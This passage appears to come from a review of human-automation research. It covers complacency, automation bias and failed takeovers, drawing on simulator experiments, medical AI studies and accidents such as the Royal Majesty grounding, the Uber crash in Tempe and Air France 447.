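In the flight simulation, a malfunction stayed visible for ten seconds. If one look at the gauges always reveals it and people look at regular intervals, someone who looks every 10 seconds will catch every failure, while someone who looks every 30 seconds will catch about a third, close to the average in the constant-reliability group. Looking every 12 seconds would give roughly the other group's 82%. Whether every 30 seconds is too seldom depends on how much the joystick and fuel tasks would suffer if the person looked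 more often, which the 1993 experiment did not measure.

For a single decision the standard is easier to state. A check pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the probability that the machine is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss it would prevent and *k* is the cost of checking. Suppose a check has a 50% chance of catching an error, an uncaught error costs 10,000 and a check costs 20. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, each check saves 50 on average and is worth making. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, each check saves only 5 and is not. The two sides balance at an error rate of 0.4%.

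A person who stops checking a very reliable machine may therefore be acting sensibly, even though some failures are then certain to get through. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who approves hundreds of small changes by an AI coding agent. Checking is even less worthwhile because people catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. If rarity reduced the chance of catching an error from 50% to 25%, the error rate would have to reach 0.8% before checking was worthwhile.

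But people rarely know *p*, and it can change without their noticing. In the earlier stethoscope example, 2 of the 884 patients the software does not flag have valve disease, an error rate of about 0.23%. With the same costs as before, listening carefully to one of these patients saves about 11 on average and costs 20, so it is not worthwhile.

If an update makes the software miss 10 patients instead of 2, the error rate rises to about 1.1%, and each check saves about 56. The physician should then listen to every unflagged patient, but a physician who has stopped doing so is unlikely to notice the change. A check can therefore be worth making even when the expected benefit to that patient doesn't justify it, because it also shows whether the software is still as accurate as it was. The inequality omits this benefit. Occasionally checking a random sample of unflagged patients would provide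 some of it with far fewer checks.

The inequality also does not fit the original experiment well. The worse software left a malfunction uncorrected for up to 70 seconds in every ten-minute block, and the better software for up to 20. Someone who checked the gauges was therefore about three and a half times as likely to find a malfunction with the worse software. If people were weighing the effort of checking against the benefit, those using the worse software should have checked more often and caught a larger share of its failures, but in that experiment they did no better than those using the better software.

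In the Toronto replication, participants whose software had a constant 56% reliability caught about as many failures as those whose software varied, and only the group with constant, highly reliable software did badly. This is what we would expect from the inequality. Each Toronto group had only six people, so the disagreement between the two experiments could be due to chance, or it could be due to a difference in procedure. It is still unclear whether any machine with constant reliability makes people inattentive, or only a reliable one.

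The inequality also doesn't explain why people look away when checking is clearly worthwhile and they have nothing better to do. And it assumes that the same person does the checking and suffers the harm from a missed error. The physician spends the extra minute listening, but the patient bears most of the harm from a missed valve defect. A physician who weighs only their own time and risk of blame may stop checking long before this is in the patient's interest.

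### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar word that people offer as an explanation without breaking it down into anything measurable. An investigator may say that a crew missed a failure because it was complacent, then cite the missed failure as evidence of complacency. No observation could prove such an explanation wrong. It also tends to end the inquiry, because it attributes the failure to the operator's state of mind and leaves the machine's design unexamined.

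This criticism is justified for the 1976 definition and for many accident reports. Parasuraman and Manzey replied by tying complacency to attention, which researchers can record. Eye trackers show how often a person looks at a display, and some simulators log every reading a person calls up. Researchers can then test whether people who miss failures checked less often beforehand, as this account predicts. The Toronto data support this prediction, at least as a correlation.

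Some researchers have also defined in advance how much checking is enough. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. The experimenters knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, and they counted how many of those the students opened. The students tended to open too few. This method answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection because it measures complacency separately from the error that complacency is supposed to explain.

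Moray and Inagaki's objection is harder to answer. Expecting people to open every relevant reading means expecting complete verification, which the checking inequality implies is often a waste of time. A student who skipped some readings when the aid was usually correct may have been using limited attention well. The experiments show that people check reliable machines less and miss failures as a result, but not that they are generally wrong to check less. That depends on the stakes and has to be worked out for each job. Two well-documented accidents show how much it also depends on what kind of check was available.

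### The *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

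Within about an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped briefly and showed the letters "DR" in small type. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 33 hours (Lee and See give 24 hours).

The officers on watch checked the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver that was misleading the autopilot, so their plots always showed the ship on course. A working Loran-C, a separate radio navigation receiver on the bridge, would have revealed the error, but they did not compare the two. The number of checks would have made them seem diligent, but in terms of the inequality, they were spending effort every hour on a check that had almost no chance of catching this failure.

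Better evidence of a problem appeared in the last few hours. One officer saw a radar echo about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that buoy. The next officer could not find the following buoy, but told the captain that he had seen it, because the position display showed that the ship had passed it. Lookouts reported lights that should not have been there. Given these signs, an error was by then far more likely, and checking would have taken a glance at the Loran-C.

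The Board named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's inadequate training and flaws in the system's design and the procedures for using it. This explanation is broader than the kind Dekker and Hollnagel criticized. Even an officer who didn't rely too much on automation could easily miss an alarm that sounds for a second and then leaves two small letters on a screen.

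### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

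The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, never settled on classifying her as a pedestrian, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay to stop the car from braking hard over false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip.

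In this case, it is easy to set a standard for how often the operator should have looked at the road. Suppose that a life is valued at $10 million, that a look at the road has an even chance of preventing a death when the system fails, and that each look takes effort worth one cent. Looking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such a failure is above two in a billion, and the chance was surely higher for a system still under test. The Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

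The crash also shows a limit of the laboratory experiments. In the 1993 study, people who had nothing to do but watch the gauges caught almost every failure. That result does not necessarily carry over to a safety operator with no other duties, because people can find their own competing task. The operator in the crash had a phone within reach, many hours to fill and a car that usually drove itself without trouble. According to a commentary on the crash published by the website Visual Expert, almost all studies find that drivers respond more slowly the longer a car has been driving itself, although most of those studies used systems that still require the driver's constant attention.

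Uber had made this lapse more likely. In the autumn before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The cameras facing the operators could have shown managers who was looking at a phone, but Uber seldom reviewed the footage. The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its inadequate measures against their complacency among the contributing factors.

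## Automation bias: how wrong advice gets accepted

The Uber operator missed a danger by looking away, but people also make mistakes by acting on false information from a machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist directed pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. About 75% of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

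The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term automation bias for relying on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, a physician might order a scan because the stethoscope's software warns of a murmur, even though the recording plainly contains none. It can also lead a person not to act because the machine gave no warning, which is called an omission error. A physician who sends home a patient with an audible murmur because the software didn't flag it has made this error.

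Omission errors overlap with complacency, but commission errors need a separate explanation because the machine's message draws the person's attention to the problem. Either error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that the machine was wrong. A physician who follows a wrong warning with no way of knowing it is wrong has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

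### Eighty students and an automated aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in an experiment they published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights in a simple simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. The eight flights included 100 events that needed their attention.

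Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
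| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None to follow |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. (Skitka's report also gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, which does not match their average of 2.44 misses out of six.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though they could have caught each error by glancing at a gauge or the map.

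The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. They gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid.

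The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed on average that it had announced 81%, so overestimating the aid was not why they followed it. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, so their opinion of it had some influence.

### Shortcuts, anchors and shared responsibility

Skitka and colleagues attributed the errors to people trying to save mental effort, since reading the aid's message takes less effort than checking four gauges and a map. If this explanation is right, the students never looked at the evidence against the aid. But they might have looked at it and given it too little weight, and the results of the flight simulation are consistent with both explanations.

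Skitka therefore gave 70 other students a written scenario that made the contrary evidence impossible to overlook. A flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and for each choice they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, which suggests that people in the simulator had not looked at the contrary evidence.

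In similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station, participants also showed no general preference for the computer, but they did prefer whichever source recommended doing something. In the flight simulation, the aid generally told students to act, while the gauges indicated that they should do nothing. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action rather than for machines.

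People may also accept wrong advice because of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or opinion they receive and adjust it too little. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), both with and without an AI's findings. When the AI had wrongly flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 63% of readings with or without the AI.

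Anchoring would produce this kind of shift, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The AI's mark may instead have made readers look harder at a harmless structure until it seemed suspicious.

Responsibility may matter too. Students in the flight simulation who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). They reported this feeling afterwards, so some may have been explaining to themselves why they had followed the aid. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. A second person made no difference to the number of errors, perhaps because each left some of the watching to the other, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve.

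People sometimes look at contrary evidence without taking it in. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded which readings people opened before accepting a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Some had not opened the readings that contradicted it, while others had opened them but either discounted what they saw or apparently failed to register it.

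Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it covers several mechanisms and can lead to the wrong remedy. For example, telling people to check more often doesn't help someone who has already checked but failed to register the answer.

People who change their minds after seeing the same AI's advice may do so for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

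### Advice that is hard to check

The difference between Skitka's scenarios and the flight simulation suggests that automation bias depends on how hard it is to verify the computer's advice. The scenarios presented the evidence for and against the advice on the same page, while students in the simulation had to look away from a demanding joystick task to find it.

Why people accept wrong advice also depends on how hard it is to get the relevant information. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in earlier work by Skitka's group, when people could easily see all the relevant information, those who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. When information was harder to get, this belief mattered less, and attention and effort mattered more.

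The checking inequality from the previous section helps explain this. Verification can be difficult because it takes a long time, which raises the cost *k*, or because the evidence is ambiguous, which lowers the chance *c* of catching an error. In the earlier example, a check was worthwhile if the machine was wrong more than 0.4% of the time. If *k* were ten times as large and *c* fell from 50% to 10%, that threshold would rise to 20%. It may therefore be sensible to accept advice that is impractical to verify, but not to ignore a gauge in plain view.

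Many checks in medicine are difficult. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram has no infallible reference to consult and must interpret the same image again. This difficulty may be why automation bias does not require competing tasks, whereas complacency generally does. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people whose only task was reading scans or interpreting electrocardiograms.

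People can skip even fairly simple checks. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the less complex cases, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. This was partly because students looked up less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

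### Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in one model because they thought attention was central to both. The model begins with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to be less attentive with a particular system. This depends on the person's character and attitude to technology, and on how much the system does and how reliably and consistently it does it.

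Whether the person then pays less attention depends on circumstances such as workload and competing tasks. A less attentive person may open fewer sources of information or look at them without processing them properly. Either way, they understand the situation less well. This does no harm if the machine is right, but if it is wrong, the person may make an omission or commission error.

The model also contains a feedback loop, which psychologists call learned carelessness. A person who skips a check and suffers no harm learns that checking was unnecessary and becomes more likely to skip the next one. If a physician stops checking software that is wrong for 1% of patients, there is a 61% chance that the first 50 unchecked patients will include no errors, and the physician may never hear about an error that does occur.

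People check a machine's advice more after they notice a failure. Manzey and colleagues found in 2012 that failures changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable performance did. But people have few failures to learn from when a machine is very reliable, and practice with it can make an experienced user less careful than a newcomer.

The model explains why both errors can occur in the same person and why experience offers limited protection. But it is hard to test as a whole because so many factors can raise or lower attention that almost any result fits. Its account of commission errors was also uncertain from the start, as Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged. There was little evidence about whether people who had seen contrary information gave it too little weight or neglected it.

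### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues think this difference matters for blame. They call automation bias weak when a person follows the machine, or relies on the absence of an alert, without consulting available evidence against it. An example is a physician who accepts the software's finding of "no murmur" without listening. They call the bias strong when the person is aware of that evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when a physician hears a murmur but still sends the patient home because the software found none.

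They regard weak bias in high-stakes work as a form of negligence, because the person ought to have looked. This holds only if someone with the expertise the job requires could have recognised the evidence with proper effort. A physician is not negligent in this sense if an impossible workload or a badly designed display made the evidence impractical to find.

In strong automation bias, a person defers to the machine rather than failing to pay attention. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person in charge of a serious decision owes those affected a justification based on the facts of the case. Saying that the software is usually right does not meet this duty when the person has seen evidence that it is wrong this time. An organisation that relies on a person to challenge the machine gains little if that person defers to it. They also argue that deferring can undermine the person's autonomy,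 for example when a radiologist acts against their own considered judgement.

People sometimes defer to a tool because of incentives rather than bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. In such cases the remedy is to change the incentives, since the users already distrust the tool.

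Jovchevski and colleagues' best evidence for strong bias comes from a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues published in 2024. Players judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. However, the players were in a laboratory game, not making professional decisions about someone's health or safety.

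In a second experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases they abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful changes, about 7% of all cases, as strong bias.

They discuss an objection to that count. An expert who is unsure may reasonably defer to a machine with a better record, and some reasonable decisions turn out badly. They reply with the example of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, then follows an AI that rates the applicant a high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contained too few people with this kind of irregular income. Low confidence does not excuse the officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the AI's rating.

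The reply works for the loan officer but not for all the pathologists. Nothing suggests that they had such a reason in all 38 cases, and chance alone could easily produce a split of 29 to 38. Whether a person deserved blame for deferring depends on what they had reason to believe about the machine and their own judgement when they made the decision, so a wrong outcome does not by itself show that they did.

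### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The most cited medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Before rating each one, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI but that the experimenters had chosen. The suggestions were correct in a practice set, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40 mammograms.

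| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was correct | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. All groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would have missed the difference between the groups.

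The 60-point gap in accuracy combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it does not show how much the wrong suggestions alone reduced accuracy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, makes clear that the baseline of about 80% is accuracy with correct advice rather than without advice. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have been right 60% of the time, for example, then correct suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones removed about 40.

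The AI was also wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the radiologists were not treating real patients. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of AI in diagnosis and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI came from single studies or studies with limited designs, and could not establish how large or lasting the harm was.

Some studies cannot separate the AI's influence from people's ordinary mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone. Recording each resident's answer before showing the AI's suggestion, as Schemmer and colleagues require, would prevent this.

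### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of whether wrong advice from a chatbot misleads physicians trained to evaluate its answers critically. The trial took place in Pakistan in mid-2025, and all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary medical references. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

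Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, but Qazi and colleagues reported an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The adjusted difference estimates the gap if the groups had been alike in the characteristics the statistical model accounts for. It is larger than the raw difference, which suggests that these characteristics slightly favoured the group with flawed advice. Such imbalances are common with only 22 people in each group.

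Both figures are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in the other three, the loss in the three with errors was about twice as large, at 23 points before adjustment and 28 after.

The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong AI advice after a 20-hour course. It does not show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Every participant could also consult AI, so the trial does not show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have without AI.

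### Outcomes that contradict the machine

Physicians in practice can sometimes find out what happened to their patients, which might correct a false belief about an AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with an invented disease and drug. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

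Participants treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they rated it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest.

The physicians' decisions helped hide the AI's error. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. Anyone who compared overall recovery rates would have thought the labels were right. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate.

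In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the "barely sensitive" ones, when the right answer was zero for both. They had good evidence against the drug, because they left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated and about 13 of those 19 recovered anyway.

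Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians knew nothing else about the disease, so giving weight to the AI's label may have been reasonable, at least at first. A high rating for a useless drug after 60 patients is harder to defend. The experiments had no group that saw the patients without labels, so they do not show how much the AI contributed to that rating. People often believe a treatment works when most patients would recover without it.

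### Wrong advice from a machine or from anyone

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the result of Qazi and colleagues' trial may have little to do with AI. Wrong information makes diagnosis worse in general, and physicians might have made the same mistakes if a colleague or a textbook had misled them. The trial cannot show whether they would have, because all of the wrong advice came from the same source.

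To separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of its source, an experiment could give some physicians no advice, some a wrong recommendation from an AI, and others the same recommendation in the same words from a colleague. Suppose the physicians were right in 75% of cases with no advice, 50% with the AI's advice and 55% with the colleague's. The AI's wrong advice would then have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, but only 5 of those points would be due to its source. Further groups given correct advice would show whether physicians trusted the AI more in general or were only worse at spotting its errors.

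The evidence so far is mixed on whether it matters that advice is labelled as coming from an AI. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, wrong advice misled physicians whether it came from an AI or a radiologist. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, without explicitly presenting the classification as an AI's. In the trust game, however, only the AI label had a significant effect.

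The objection is therefore plausible for medical diagnosis. If it is right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for much of what these experiments measured. Hospitals would still have a problem, because an AI can give an opinion on every case, rather than only the few difficult ones a colleague advises on, and can repeat the same mistake for every physician who uses it.

### Physicians' notes in two Chinese hospitals

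Wrong advice in an experiment may also affect people more than AI advice does in daily practice. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of automation bias in a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the consultation, some patients described their symptoms to a chatbot, which sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Other patients saw the specialist without using the chatbot.

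The researchers used 876 of the specialists' notes to train a program to tell the two groups apart. If specialists had been copying the chatbot's text or adopting its way of reasoning, the program should have found a difference, but it did no better than chance. The notes also didn't differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone, so the reports did affect how specialists worked.

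This is evidence against wholesale copying, but we can learn little from it about how specialists respond to wrong advice. The researchers did not plant errors in the reports, and a specialist can accept a wrong diagnosis and write it up in their own words. Specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report. They read it on the patient's phone, which the researchers had arranged to stop them from copying the text into their notes.

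## Taking over from a failing system

Taking over from a failing system is harder than rejecting one wrong diagnosis, after which a physician can carry on working as before. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to override the machine, and then do the task unaided. Complacency makes people slow to notice the problem, and automation bias makes them reluctant to override the machine. Long reliance on a machine can also leave them with a poor grasp of the situation and out of practice at the task.

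All four steps have to succeed, so a physician with an 80% chance of completing each one, given success at the earlier steps, would complete the takeover only 41% of the time.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) lists the crash among the disasters in which people could not cope when automation failed. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report.

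The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly while the captain rested. An alarm alerted them at once, and they did not have to decide whether to override the autopilot because it was already off.

The crew failed to understand the situation and to control the aircraft by hand. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to the BEA, the crew never understood that they were in a stall and so never tried to recover. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the airspeed readings had come back within about a minute.

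The stall warning later became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it started again when the pilots correctly lowered the nose. A pilot relying on the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

The BEA found that neither co-pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They may never have had the skill they needed, rather than having lost it through reliance on automation. Since the autopilot normally flies at that height, they had little chance to learn it on the job.

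### Bainbridge's ironies

A quarter of a century earlier, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had explained why a takeover like this is likely to go badly. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they cannot automate, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong.
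2. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use.
3. Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge of the process. People acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often.
4. Diagnosis also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build.
5. An operator who only watches a machine does not practise the skill, use the knowledge or build the picture.
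6. A takeover usually comes when the process is behaving abnormally, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation does.

It follows that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do well.

Bainbridge described how operators lose manual skill. An experienced operator can change a plant's output with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may now do the same, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own poor control. Operators can lose their up-to-date picture of the process just as easily. In manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

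Bainbridge thought the monitoring itself was close to impossible. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

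She also pointed out that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. This is the weakest part of her argument when applied to medicine, because people can often test an answer that they could not have produced. A physician who hears faint murmurs less well than the software can still order an echocardiogram to check its result. The argument is stronger for an aircraft or a chemical plant, where the situation may change before any test is finished.

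The fifth premise fails if operators practice regularly, and Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice on the job. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

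### Situation awareness

Researchers now usually call an operator's up-to-date picture "situation awareness". In the engineer Mica Endsley's model, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot with full situation awareness in a stall sees that the aircraft is losing height, realises that the wings have stalled, and foresees that pulling the nose up will prolong the stall.

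In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness. They had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on experts' knowledge, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept.

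Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who is given an answer may only glance at the information they would have had to work through to produce it themselves. Endsley and Kiris called the resulting difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Despite the name, it also affects people who are formally in or on the loop, such as a physician who approves every scan but has stopped thinking about the patients.

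Wickens describes an experiment that provides evidence that understanding the situation helps people take over. Forty-eight people with experience of air traffic control used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several sessions without an error, the software recommended a move that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third one. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes. They handled this first failure much better than the others and could answer more questions about the state of the airspace.

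### The lumberjack effect

If passive processing is the problem, then the more a machine had been doing for people, the worse they should do after it fails. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey examined this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more at a given stage of the work or also took over a later stage.

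Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the machines in each experiment by automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the measured result always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
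|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a designer cannot use them to judge whether the everyday gain outweighs the loss when automation fails.

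The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only gathered or analysed information with machines that also helped choose an action. In the stethoscope example, the first kind of software would warn of a murmur, and the second would also recommend which patients to scan. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggested that people stay aware of the situation when they choose an action themselves. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and acting wherever a takeover might matter.

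The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is limited. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured how well people did the task by hand after a failure, and the same research group ran both.

Wickens describes another experiment with the same pattern. Each volunteer moved a simulated robotic arm unaided, by steering along a guidance line on a screen, or by letting an autopilot follow the line. The line was correct for six trials, but on the seventh it led into a table. People with the autopilot performed best on the first six trials and worst on the seventh. Those who steered along the line themselves got some of the benefit and lost little when it failed.

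### Challenges from nuclear crews and air traffic control

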